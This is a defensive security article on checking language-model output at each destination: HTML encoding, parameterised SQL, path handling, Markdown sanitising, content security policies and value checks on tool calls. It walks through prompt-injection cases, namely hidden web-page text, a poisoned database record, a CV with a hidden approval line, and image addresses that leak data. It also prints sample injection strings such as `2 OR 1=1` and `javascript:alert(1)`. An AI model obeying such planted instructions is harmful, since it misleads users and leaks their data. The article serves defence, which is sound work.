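# Checking language-model output at each destination: HTML encoding, SQL parameters, path canonicalisation and human approval against one general filter

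## How model output becomes input to other programs

Many applications pass a large language model's text straight to another program. A browser displays it, a database runs it as part of a query, a file system uses it as a file name, or a payment service treats it as a payment order. A sink is the place where a program acts on a value. Each sink interprets text by its own rules, so the application needs some check between the model and the sink. Broadly, developers can either run everything the model writes through a single filter or build a separate check for each sink.

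### One answer, four sinks

Take an invented case. A shop that sells keyboards runs an assistant that answers customers, files notes about them and can pay refunds. A customer named O'Brien complains about a missing key on order 7715, and the model returns four fields:

```
reply:     Your new <Enter> key is in the post.
customer:  O'Brien
file:      ../orders/7715.txt
refund:    400
```

When the model finishes its answer, nothing outside the model has changed. Ordinary code written by the shop's programmers then splits the answer into fields and sends each one to its destination.

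The reply goes to the chat page. If the code inserts it unchanged, the browser treats `<Enter>` as an HTML tag and doesn't display it, so O'Brien sees "Your new key is in the post". The missing word does little harm, but the browser may also run a script included in a reply, with whatever access the customer's login gives, which is known as cross-site scripting (XSS).

The name goes into a database query. SQL, the command language of most such databases, uses apostrophes to mark where text begins and ends. Code that builds the query by joining strings puts an apostrophe on each side of the name, so the one inside O'Brien ends the text early. The database then parses "Brien" as part of the command and stops with an error. A carefully chosen, longer "name" could have completed the command and changed what it did. In both the page and the query, the programmer meant a value as data, but the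 receiving program read it as part of its instructions. This kind of fault is called injection.

The third field names the file for the assistant's note. The code puts the folder `notes/` in front of that name, but the two dots in the name mean "go up one folder", so the note overwrites the order record.

The refund is a tool call. The model only writes the tool's name and some arguments, and the application runs the function. This call is well formed, with no stray apostrophe and a valid number as the amount, but the amount is wrong because the model wrote 400 and O'Brien paid 40.

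The shop could run two checks on the refund field. A type check tests the form of a value, for instance that the refund is a positive number, so 400 passes. A value check tests whether the rules allow that value in this field, for this user, at this time. It looks up order 7715, finds a payment of 40, and rejects the refund. Both checks are deterministic, which means they use ordinary code rather than a model's judgement and give the same result for the same value and system state.

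Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace the same path, from prompt through model to sink, for eight familiar kinds of web attack. They find that the model usually carries an outsider's influence to a component that trusts its input too much, rather than creating a new flaw. A survey by Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, also treats models as intermediaries and maps the problem onto two entries in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses: failing to encode output properly and rebuilding program objects from untrusted data. Programmers knew about both weaknesses long before they began connecting language models to other programs, and the established fixes still work.

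### Why the text is untrusted

The working rule is to treat model output as untrusted, as if an outsider had written it, because an outsider may well have influenced it. Whoever controls the prompt can steer the output. Passing that output to another program therefore resembles "providing users indirect access to additional functionality", according to *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. In the keyboard shop, anyone who can chat with the assistant has some influence over the refund function.

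Malicious instructions can reach an assistant through the web pages it reads as well as through the user's message, and a page can contain text that no human visitor sees. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes Brave's test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets AI agents browse the web. Brave hid instructions in invisible text on a page and asked the service to summarise the page, a routine task. Such pages exist outside tests too. Google scanned successive versions of a public archive of the web and found a 32% relative rise in malicious planted instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. That figure doesn't show how common such instructions are, and the researchers found no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

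Attackers can also reach the model through stored records, a third and slower route. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier demonstration on a chatbot that answers questions from a database of job advertisements. The attacker adds a record and uses its text to tell the model that the real answer is that there are no postings. The record has no effect until another user asks what jobs are open, when the chatbot can answer that there are none. Checking that user's message would not reveal the attack, because the question is an ordinary one.

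Model output can also cause problems without an attack. In the keyboard shop example, the customer's name really was O'Brien, and the model simply got the refund wrong. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition of OWASP's list as warning that when confident output drives a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti, a security vendor, gives a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant files a critical ticket for a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer loses three hours. A value check at the refund function rejects the 400 whether someone planted it or the model made it up.

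### No separate channel for data

Prompt injection is text that a model reads and obeys as an instruction although neither its user nor its operator gave it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Its author is David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. Developers know how to prevent SQL injection, so the similar name encourages the hope that hostile instructions can be stopped before the model reads them, which would be simpler than checking its output. The article in effect corrects the NCSC's own suggestion in 2023 that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", which is quoted in Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

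Whether instructions can be kept separate from data depends on how the receiving program handles its input. A database engine carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the two are different in kind, a fix can separate them. Parameterisation does this by sending the command and the values separately, so that no value can become part of the command. A language model has no such division, because it takes in a single run of text and predicts the next token, a small piece of text. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model receives the request and the CV as one text and may act on instructions in either.

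Developers can make the attack harder by training models to give their own instructions priority, marking the outside text as data, or trying to detect attempts. David C describes these as efforts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the article describes a language model as "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the consequences. It therefore recommends relying more on deterministic safeguards, which contain no model, to constrain what the system can do. It also repeats a rule of thumb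 from a public exchange between two developers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

This argument is based on how present models work and is not a proof. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, which leaves open the possibility that a different architecture could do so. But a developer connecting a model to a database today cannot write a prompt that gives the protection of a parameterised query. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, reports that OWASP's 2026 edition also states that there is no clean equivalent.

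The same reasoning is more encouraging for output, because the programs that receive it do keep instructions and data apart. A database can treat a name purely as a value, and a browser can display an angle bracket purely as a character, if the code that sends them the text passes it correctly. This is enough for the first two fields of the keyboard shop's answer, but not for the refund, where the payment service processed the instruction as the programmer intended and the amount was wrong.

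### OWASP's entry and its newer edition

OWASP defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitising and handling of model output before it goes to other components. The entry gives five examples, and they cover most of the sinks that matter:

- An application feeds model output to a system shell, or to a function that runs text as code, and an attacker can run programs on the server.
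- A browser interprets JavaScript or Markdown from the model, with XSS as the result.
- A database executes queries from the model without parameterisation.
- Code builds file paths out of model output, and a path leads outside the intended folder.
- Model text goes unescaped into an email template, which can help phishing.

OWASP's seven recommendations start with treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends to backend functions. Developers should also follow OWASP's longer verification standard, encode output before showing it to users, choose the encoding by where the text will go, and use parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output. A strict content security policy, which tells the browser what a page may load and run, limits the damage if a script gets through. Logging helps developers spot attempted attacks.

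The entry's advice is sound but uneven. It names specific techniques for browsers and databases, but for file paths and shells it gives only the general advice to validate. Its most specific advice also doesn't cover one of its scenarios, in which a user asks an SQL-writing chat feature to delete every table and the model writes the query. Parameterisation wouldn't prevent this, because it only stops values from altering a command, and here the command itself is harmful.

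OWASP (2026) released a newer edition, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, in August 2026. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. It is now labelled LLM10:2026, and LLM05 means data and model poisoning, so a reference to "LLM05" needs its year. The entry began in 2023 as LLM02, insecure output handling, according to Respan. The fall in rank is weak evidence that the risk has shrunk, because the list ranks priorities, so an entry can drop when others rise, and because practitioners' votes supply three quarters of the weight. The remaining quarter comes from 6,639 recorded incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems*. According to Invicti, the entry now also covers terminals and code editors that act on control sequences in model text, and chat programs that can leak data by automatically fetching links in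 an answer.

"Excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth place to third. Both entries apply to tool calls. In the keyboard shop, failing to check the refund is improper output handling, and letting the assistant pay out any sum without anyone's approval is excessive agency.

### One filter or a check at each sink

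A general filter is a single check, either a list of patterns or a trained classifier, that examines all model output regardless of destination. One team can maintain it in one place, and it covers a new destination on the day somebody adds it. In the keyboard shop, it would read all four fields and pass or block the answer without any information about where each field was going, and the case against it starts with that missing information.

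With a check at each sink, the page code encodes the reply for HTML, the database code sends the name as a separate value, the file code resolves the path to its real location before writing, and the refund function looks up the order. Each check is small, but somebody has to find every sink, learn its rules and write the check, and a forgotten sink gets no protection. For some actions, a person may do the check. Constantin reports that Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 list and works for the security company Exabeam, recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse and a point that enforces policy between the model and everything downstream.

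An application can use both a general filter and checks at each destination, and many do. Developers need to know which they can rely on if the other fails. OWASP's advice to encode by destination and the NCSC's preference for deterministic safeguards both point towards checks at the destination, but these are expert judgements based on several kinds of evidence.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

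Reasoning from how an interpreter works gives the strongest but narrowest results. If a database receives a name separately from the command, no name can alter the command, not even a string nobody has thought of yet. This guarantee holds only if the code does keep the two separate and the database software has no faults. It doesn't establish whether the name is the right one or how many developers write their code this way.

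Experiments can measure how often failures occur under the conditions of the test. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application called TicketOracle, in which a model could make the server send web requests, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The models varied substantially in susceptibility, although the weakness was in the application around them. A failure rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another's, which matters because developers change models often.

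Audits of software in use can show that a product has a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. They can also show how common the flaw is among the products examined, though those products may not be representative of others.

Incident reports prove that a failure has happened, but they are a much worse guide to how often it happens. Prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote for OWASP's 2026 list, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but a rare attack would leave the same short record as a common one that defenders mostly stop.

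## Why one filter cannot suit every destination

A browser, a database and a command shell (the program that runs typed commands) all begin by parsing the text they receive. They apply a grammar, the rules for how the pieces of a language fit together, and build a parse tree, which records which pieces contain which others. For example, a database query can contain a condition, which contains a comparison, which contains a column name and a value. Each program has its own grammar, so the same characters can produce very different trees.

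### What injection does to a parse tree

In 2006 Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, published the first formal definition of these attacks. Their example is an online shop's page that lists a customer's stored credit cards. The code puts a name and a card type into a query, and an ordinary customer produces this:

```
SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2
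```

The programmer has taken care with apostrophes and doubles each one, which tells the database that it is part of the text. But the card type is a number, and SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers. If a customer sends `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, there is no apostrophe to double, and the condition gets a different tree:

```
Intended                     With 2 OR 1=1

AND                          OR
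├─ uname = 'John'            ├─ AND
└─ cardtype = 2              │  ├─ uname = 'John'
                             │  └─ cardtype = 2
                             └─ 1 = 1
```

Since 1=1 is always true, the database returns every card number in the table.

In the intended tree, each value fills exactly one position. In the other, the customer's text starts inside one comparison and ends in a different branch, so no single part of the tree contains exactly that text. Su and Wassermann use this difference as their test. The programmer first chooses which grammatical forms a value may take, such as a number or a piece of quoted text. A query is then an attack if it parses and at least one value from outside does not exactly fill a part of the tree that has a permitted form. *Command injection attacks, continuations, and the Lambek calculus* (2016) states more simply that the user's data should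 go into the tree as a leaf.

By this definition, the apostrophe in O'Brien that broke the keyboard shop's query is a fault but not an attack, because the query doesn't parse. The definition also assumes that the programmer's part of the query is as intended, so it is little help when a model writes the whole query.

Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a program called SQLCHECK. It puts a marker before and after every value from outside, then parses the finished query with a modified SQL grammar that accepts markers only around a permitted form. SQLCHECK blocks any query that doesn't parse. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it stopped all 18,424 attack requests and let through all 3,824 legitimate ones, taking about three milliseconds per query. Another research group had compiled the attacks from published advisories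 and similar lists, so nobody had designed them to beat SQLCHECK.

Ray and Ligatti criticise this definition in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012) because the text `exit()` can fill one position exactly, as a function call, and the database will still run the function. Su and Wassermann's programmer could forbid function calls, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that programmers would know which forms to forbid. The test can also reject harmless queries, such as when a program joins a file name and an extension into one piece of quoted text, because neither fills the position alone. Ray and Ligatti propose instead allowing outside text to form only finished values, such as a number or a quoted name, which leave the database nothing to compute. They also prove, for a simplified version of SQL, that any program that always copies some outside text unchanged into its queries is open to attack.

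Applying either definition requires the grammar of the destination, the rest of the command, and a record of which parts came from outside. A general filter has only the value. Su and Wassermann give the example of `DROP TABLE employee`, which can be a command to delete a table or harmless quoted text, depending on the query around it. A filter that checks only those words will sometimes block a harmless note or pass a command. More training or a longer list of patterns may improve the filter's guess, but can't supply the missing information.

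### One name in four places

Suppose the keyboard shop gains a business customer called `O'Brien & Sons <Cork>`. The name is unusual but legitimate. The assistant includes the name in an answer, and the shop's code uses it on a web page, in a database query, in a file name, and as an argument to a program that prints address labels.

| Destination | What is special there | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
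| Text on an HTML page | `<` and `&`, and quotation marks inside a tag's attributes | `O&#x27;Brien &amp; Sons &lt;Cork&gt;` |
| Text value in SQL | The apostrophe | The name unchanged, sent separately from the query |
| File path on Linux | `/`, and the folder names `.` and `..` | A file name that the program generates, with the customer's name kept in the database |
| Command argument | In a shell, spaces, quotation marks, `&`, `;`, `<`, `>`, `$` and others | The name unchanged, as one item in a list of arguments, with no shell involved |

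If the code inserted the name unchanged, the web page would lose `<Cork>` just as it lost `<Enter>`, and the apostrophe would break the query again. A Linux file system would accept the name because none of its punctuation has a special meaning in a path, though Windows forbids the angle brackets. In a shell command, however, spaces separate arguments, an apostrophe opens a quotation, an ampersand ends one command and starts the next, and angle brackets redirect a program's input and output.

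Only the web page needs a rewritten version of the name. The database and the label printer should receive exactly what the customer typed, and the code protects them by how it passes the name. It is safest to leave the name out of the file path.

### Rewriting or deleting everywhere

Now suppose the shop applies one of these rewritings to everything, and chooses HTML encoding because most answers end up on a page. The encoded name contains no apostrophe, so it would not break the query. But the database would hold `O&#x27;Brien &amp; Sons &lt;Cork&gt;`, and a search for O'Brien would find nothing. If the page code later encodes the stored name again, as it should, the customer would see the codes on screen. The encoding makes matters worse in a shell, which treats ampersands and semicolons as the end of a command. The original name had one ampersand and no semicolons, and the encoded name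 has four of each.

Doubling the apostrophe is right for text inside an SQL query but works no better elsewhere. The web page shows `O''Brien` and still loses `<Cork>`. In a shell, the original apostrophe opened a quotation that never closed, so the command at least failed. The shell discards the doubled apostrophe as an empty quotation and carries on to the ampersand. Neither rewriting changes `../orders/7715.txt`, the file name that overwrote an order record.

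A stricter filter might delete every character that has a special meaning in any destination. The customer's name becomes "OBrien Sons Cork", `7715.txt` becomes `7715txt`, and email addresses lose their dots. *Don’t try to sanitize input. Escape output* (2020) describes a couple who sign up as Bob & Jane Smith. The site strips the ampersand and records them as one person, Bob Jane Smith.

Despite this loss, the filter still lets through `2 OR 1=1`, which contains only letters, digits, spaces and an equals sign. As Su and Wassermann note, an application that forbids apostrophes rejects a customer named O'Brian and remains open to injection through numbers. Deleting spaces and the equals sign as well would stop that example, but it would also run every customer's words together. It wouldn't stop one of Ray and Ligatti's examples, in which the program writes a pair of brackets after the user's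 text, so that the four letters `exit` are enough to call a function. No usable filter can delete letters. Nor would a character filter catch the refund of 400 on an order of 40, since the amount contains only digits.

### Magic quotes

PHP, a widely used language for building websites, had a feature called magic quotes that applied one fixed rewrite to data from visitors before the program's first line ran. According to the PHP Manual's *What are Magic Quotes*, it put a backslash in front of every apostrophe, double quotation mark, backslash and null character in data from web addresses, forms and cookies, and it was on by default. It was meant to protect beginners. A 2006 copy of the PHP Manual's *Why use Magic Quotes* said that SQL injection was still possible but that the feature reduced the risk.

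Magic quotes prepared every value for a database, wherever the value was going. With the feature on, the keyboard shop's customer would have arrived as `O\'Brien & Sons <Cork>`. A web page would show the backslash and still lose `<Cork>`, because the feature left angle brackets alone. For the same reason, it did nothing to stop scripts in pages. The PHP Manual mentions emails from web forms that arrived full of stray backslashes. If a programmer already escaped the data (marked the special characters as plain text), magic quotes escaped it a second time. In the PHP Manual's example, the name O'reilly ends up with three backslashes.

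The feature was unreliable even for databases. It put backslashes before quotation marks, so `2 OR 1=1`, which contains none, passed unchanged into queries that expected a number. By default it also ignored text that a program read back from its own database, so a stored value could alter a later query. Databases also escape apostrophes differently. *Why Magic Quotes are gone in PHP 7*, by the consultancy thePHP.cc, explains that the SQL standard calls for a second apostrophe, not a backslash. A database that follows the standard strictly may not treat the backslash as an escape. PHP had a separate setting that doubled apostrophes, but a programmer had to know which database would receive the value. The PHP Manual's *addslashes* page eventually recommended using the escaping function made for the specific database.

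thePHP.cc's main objection is that magic quotes escaped data too early, before anyone could know its destination. A second objection is that an administrator could switch the feature on or off, so a programmer couldn't tell whether the data had already been escaped. An application meant to run on many servers had to check the setting, undo the escaping if necessary, and then escape the data properly for its destination.

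Opinions differ on whether the feature improved security. Su and Wassermann group it with other filters that are better than no checking but can't guarantee anything about the structure of the query. PHP Architect's *Magic Quotes* (2005), a magazine column, argues that applications were less secure with it on because it hid mistakes from programmers. A customer name such as O'Brien would otherwise cause a database error, which would show the programmer that the query was unsafe. The feature makes the query appear to work, so the programmer never learns to escape the data. Both views are expert judgements, and neither source includes measurements of how many attacks the feature stopped or how many mistakes it hid.

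*Magical Quotes in PHP* (Olson, 2008) proposed deprecating magic quotes in PHP 5.3 and removing them in version 6. The developers accepted the plan and deprecated the feature in 5.3.0, released in 2009, but version 6 never appeared, and they removed it in 5.4.0, in 2012. *Magic Quotes in PHP, the Finalé* (Convissor, 2011) had warned that people were relying on the feature without knowing it, and that switching it off without a clear warning would open security holes. The PHP Manual's *Backward Incompatible Changes* told programmers that applications relying on magic quotes might need updating to avoid such holes.

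Magic quotes rewrote data entering a program, while a general filter on model output rewrites data leaving a model. Both sit at much the same point in the application, before the code has sent each value to its destination. Like magic quotes, the filter could also lead developers to leave out the proper checks because it seems to handle the problem.

### Libraries that strip suspicious patterns

Some current libraries apply the deleting approach to language-model output. *llm-output-sanitizer-py* is a small Python package that cleans the output before it reaches HTML, SQL, a shell or Markdown, the formatting language that many chat programs use. The developer passes it the text and the name of the destination. In the package's own example, the destination is Markdown, and the text contains a script tag, the words "Drop table users" and a shell command that deletes files. The library replaces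 the tags with a note that it has removed HTML, and "Drop" with a note that it has removed SQL.

The developer named Markdown as the sink, but the library still removed "Drop", which is an ordinary word there and matters only in a different sink. The library replaces only that word, so a reply asking a customer to drop a parcel at the post office might well lose its verb too. This filtering would also protect a database poorly, because `2 OR 1=1` contains no command word such as "drop", and a pattern broad enough to catch "or" would damage a lot of ordinary English.

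*output-sanitize-rs*, a Rust version, also lets the caller choose an output target, though its introductory example cleans a greeting with the default settings, without specifying a target. Both packages are translations of the same JavaScript original, so they don't provide independent support for its design.

Other libraries do less and suit their destination better. Patitas, a Python library for Markdown, works on a parsed document. Its *LLM Safety* documentation describes one policy for text sent to a model, one for users' content on the web and a strict one that keeps minimal text, although the first two are currently identical. Developers can also build a policy from parts that handle document elements such as HTML, links, images and code blocks. For example, a policy could remove HTML and allow only links that begin with `https` or `mailto`. Another Python library, all2md, offers four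 ways of treating HTML: leave it alone, encode it all, drop it all, or keep the safe elements. Given the same short script, its encoding mode returns text that a browser would display harmlessly, while its sanitising mode returns nothing. Either result could be correct, because a programming tutorial needs to display the script and a customer review probably doesn't.

So even a single destination can need more than one rule. *Don’t try to sanitize input. Escape output* makes a similar point about a page that copies a user's name into JavaScript. Stripping angle brackets and ampersands leaves the page open to attack, because the dangerous character inside a quoted JavaScript value is the quotation mark.

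### A filter that knows the destination

A filter could take a value's destination as a second input, then encode the value for HTML, double its apostrophes for SQL or quote it as a shell argument. The argument about parse trees doesn't rule this out, and good versions exist. The Go programming language's template system works out whether a value will land in HTML, a style sheet or JavaScript, and escapes it to match. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (2015) goes further by having the developer define the output language's grammar and an encoder for each context in which data can appear. Software then reverses the parsing process, writing the document from its tree.

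But a function like this contains separate rules for HTML, SQL, paths and the shell, plus a step that chooses between them, so it is a set of destination-specific checks in one package. It also loses the main attraction of a general filter, because a new destination has no protection until somebody writes its rule. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* openly accepts this extra work, stating that developers need to define the language of every document their system exchanges if they are to prevent injection. It also observes that programmers often join strings together precisely because that needs no such definition.

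A filter placed directly after the model also runs too early. It receives the keyboard shop's whole answer before any code has separated the name from the refund. The function has to run later, where the code is about to use each field, to apply the right rule. A customer's name may also go into the database today and onto a web page next month, and no single rewriting can suit both. The usual solution is to store the name as the customer wrote it and encode it each time a page displays it.

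A function that takes text and returns text also cannot protect the database query. In the table above, the correct form for both the database and the label printer is the name unchanged. The code protects the query by sending the name separately from the SQL, and rewriting the name cannot achieve this. The function would have to make the database call itself. For the refund, it would also have to look up order 7715, and it would then be the refund function's own value check.

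With a general filter, one team can also maintain the rules in one place, and other programmers can call them without learning each destination's grammar. That is a good reason to put the checks in a shared library, but each check still has to match its destination.

### The alerts of 2024

US government advice for ordinary software is divided the same way. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published alerts on four classes of flaw that attackers were exploiting, each with its own remedy.

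CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends parameterised queries against SQL injection. On filtering, it adds that cleaning up input may prevent some attacks, but that such techniques "are brittle, difficult to enforce at scale, and frequently can be bypassed."

For file paths, *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software* recommends giving each file a random identifier and storing the details elsewhere. If a developer does use outside text in a file name, the recommended fallback is to restrict that text strictly, for example to letters and digits. This character filter is reasonable because it applies only to file names, where losing an ampersand does little harm.

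For shell commands, *Eliminating OS Command Injection Vulnerabilities* recommends built-in functions that keep a command separate from its arguments. For example, a Python programmer should create a folder with the function for that purpose instead of building a shell command. A footnote adds that the folder's name could still lead outside the intended location, and refers to the alert on paths. The remedy for shell injection does not solve this problem, because the function takes a path as its argument and the file system interprets it.

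For scripts in web pages, *Malicious Cyber Actors Use Cross-Site Scripting Vulnerability to Compromise Systems* recommends using modern web frameworks that make output encoding easy and validating input for both structure and meaning. The agencies give sanitising a larger role here. If a team can't use such a framework, they accept either escaping or sanitising for everything the page displays.

The alerts concern conventional software and contain no experiments, so they support the argument from grammars with expert advice but don't test it. According to the alerts, many developers don't use sink-specific checks. MySQL, a popular database, introduced a way of separating commands from data in 2004, yet twenty years later SQL injection was still common enough to need an alert. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities included 55 path flaws. The agencies recommend making the safe method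 the default and enforcing it automatically. For shell commands, they suggest rules that reject risky calls when a programmer submits new code, so that code with a forgotten check is blocked before it reaches customers.

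## HTML and Markdown: encoding and sanitising

The keyboard shop's chat page is a single sink, but the browser uses several parsers to display it. The HTML parser runs first and passes web addresses to a URL parser, scripts to the JavaScript engine, and style rules, which set colours and layout, to a CSS parser. Developers call each kind of place where text can appear a context. The special characters differ between contexts, so encoding text for HTML requires several rules.

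### How a browser changes context

The HTML parser starts in ordinary element text. An opening angle bracket takes it into a tag, where a quotation mark opens an attribute's value and a second one closes it. In both text and attribute values, the parser turns codes such as `&amp;` into the characters they stand for. The attribute's name then determines how the browser uses its value. A `title` remains text, an `href` goes to the URL parser, an `onclick` to the JavaScript engine, and a `style` to the CSS parser. Inside a `<script>` element, the parser does not decode these codes and passes everything before the closing tag to the JavaScript engine.

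OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* has a rule for each context. Applied to the shop's business customer, `O'Brien & Sons <Cork>`, they give these results:

| Context | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Element text | Replace `&`, `<`, `>` and both quotation marks with HTML codes | `O&#x27;Brien &amp; Sons &lt;Cork&gt;` |
| Quoted attribute | Encode as an attribute value, and always put quotation marks around it | `title="O&#x27;Brien &amp; Sons &lt;Cork&gt;"` |
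| Value inside a URL | Use percent codes for the value, then HTML codes for the whole address | `href="/search?name=O%27Brien%20%26%20Sons%20%3CCork%3E"` |
| Script string | Use a library that escapes for JavaScript and for the HTML around it | `"O\u0027Brien \u0026 Sons \u003CCork\u003E"` |
| Style | Allow outside text only as a property's value, preferably from a fixed list | No place for a customer's name |

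One context can also contain another. Suppose a button has the attribute `onclick="greet('O&#x27;Brien')"`. The name is correctly encoded for HTML, but the HTML parser decodes it before the JavaScript engine receives the code. The engine gets `greet('O'Brien')`, and the apostrophe ends the string early, as it did in the database query. phpFashion's *Escaping*, an older programming guide, explains that script in an attribute needs both JavaScript escaping and HTML encoding, while script inside a `<script>` element needs only JavaScript escaping. OWASP advises avoiding the problem by attaching a fixed function to the button and passing the name to it as data.

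Even correct encoding isn't always enough. The string `javascript:alert(1)` is the usual textbook demonstration, and it only makes the browser show a box containing the number 1. It has none of the five characters that HTML encoding replaces, so it comes through unchanged:

```
<p>javascript:alert(1)</p>
<p title="javascript:alert(1)">Order 7715</p>
<a href="javascript:alert(1)">Order 7715</a>
```

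In the first line the customer sees the string as text, and in the second it appears as a label when the mouse rests on the paragraph. In the third, clicking the link runs the code. The part of an address before the colon is its scheme, which determines how the browser handles the rest. With the `javascript` scheme, the browser runs the rest as a program. Encoding kept the string inside the attribute but didn't make the address safe. The remedy is a value check that reduces the address to a standard form and accepts only the `http` and `https` schemes. React 19, a widely used library for building pages, blocks `javascript:` addresses automatically, though OWASP warns that this doesn't replace an application's own checks.

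Code running in the page can often avoid encoding by assigning the reply to an ordinary element's `textContent` property, because the browser then displays the string without parsing it as HTML. This resembles sending a name to a database separately from the query. The code should pass the original, unencoded text, since any HTML codes in it, such as `&lt;`, would appear on screen. The similar property `innerHTML` does parse the string, and using it causes many faults.

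### Why chat pages are harder

Models usually write chat replies in Markdown, in which `**in the post**` means bold type and `[text](address)` makes a link, and the page's code converts this to HTML. If the code encodes the HTML after the conversion, the customer sees the tags instead of bold type. If it encodes the Markdown first, quotations lose their formatting because the `>` that introduces them has become `&gt;`, and programming examples show `&lt;` in place of `<` because the converter encodes them a second time. Encoding first would also leave a link such as `[Track it](javascript:alert(1))` intact, because HTML encoding doesn't change brackets, and a converter that doesn't check addresses would then produce a link that runs JavaScript when clicked.

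Websites had this problem long before chatbots, in editors that let users format their own posts. Encoding a post would prevent XSS but destroy the formatting, so OWASP recommends sanitising it, which means parsing the markup and keeping only the elements and attributes on an allow-list. Model output can now cause XSS too, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat page.

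### A safe order for Markdown

Suppose the assistant writes this reply:

```
Your new <Enter> key is **in the post**.
[Track order 7715](https://keyboards.example/track/7715)
```

The code first converts the Markdown with raw HTML switched off. Markdown can contain HTML tags, and some converters pass them through by default. With raw HTML off, a suitable converter encodes `<Enter>` as text, so O'Brien sees the name of the key. Some converters delete the tag, and the word disappears again.

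Next, a sanitiser parses the resulting HTML into a tree and removes everything that isn't on the allow-list. A shop's chat page might allow paragraphs, lists, bold type, code samples and links, but not scripts, forms or embedded pages. This step is useful even when raw HTML is turned off, because converters have bugs and extensions for features such as diagrams can add their own HTML. The sanitiser runs after the conversion because `[Track it](...)` contains no HTML link to inspect until it has been converted.

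The code then checks the scheme and host of every link and image, ideally while the reply is still a tree. At that stage each address is a separate value, so the code can delete a bad one without cutting up text.

After that, the code should insert the result without editing it as a string. For example, the shop might add a last step that searches the finished HTML for order numbers and turns each into a link. If a number appears inside a `title` attribute, a quotation mark in the new link closes that attribute early, and text the sanitiser had checked as an attribute value becomes part of the tag. OWASP warns that modifying sanitised content can easily undo the protection, and that a library that receives the content may also alter it. OWASP recommends the sanitiser DOMPurify, updated regularly because browsers change and researchers keep finding ways past sanitisers.

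In newer browsers, the `setHTML()` function sanitises a string and inserts it in one operation, so no code can change the sanitised string before it is inserted. Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026). In Mozilla's example, the function receives a heading that contains an image with a script attached, and it keeps the heading and its text but removes the image. Developers can replace the default allow-list with their own. The function doesn't check addresses against the shop's list of trusted hosts, so that check must be done separately.

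### A policy as the second barrier

If a script gets past encoding and sanitising, the content security policy that the server sends with the page may still stop it. The stricter kind of policy gives each page load an unguessable token, called a nonce. The browser runs only scripts that carry the nonce, so it blocks a script that arrives in a model's reply, which doesn't have it.

The older kind of content security policy lists trusted hosts and has a poor record. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* cites a 2016 Google study, which found that attackers could get around 94.68% of the policies that tried to restrict scripts. This was mainly because 14 of the 15 most commonly listed script hosts offered something an attacker could use. Report URI sells monitoring for these policies, but the result it cites reflects badly on most of them.

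Web Almanac's *Security*, part of a yearly survey of the web, found a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% the year before. Of the policies that restrict scripts, 92% included a keyword that allows scripts written directly into the page. Browsers can ignore that keyword when a policy also uses nonces, but only about 20% of the policies used them, so most would probably not have stopped an injected script. OWASP therefore treats the policy as an extra layer of defence. Policies are easy to get wrong, and imposing a single one on every application in a company tends to break some of them and lead to exemptions.

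### Images that send data out

A remote image can leak private data without running any script. Suppose a reply contains this:

```
![logo](https://images.example/logo.png?ref=7715)
```

The browser requests the picture as soon as the reply appears, and `images.example` receives the whole address, including the order number. If a planted instruction made the model put private data in the address, the host's owner can read it in the server's log. The customer doesn't need to click anything and may not notice the picture, which can be a single pixel.

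Neither encoding nor sanitising is designed to stop a leak through an image address. The address is well formed and uses `https`, and many allow-lists include `img`. Tools built against XSS may deliberately ignore such addresses. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes a checker at Google that exempts image addresses because no modern browser runs script from one. That exemption is right for preventing scripts, but it leaves the leak open. A value check is needed to determine whether this page may request this address now.

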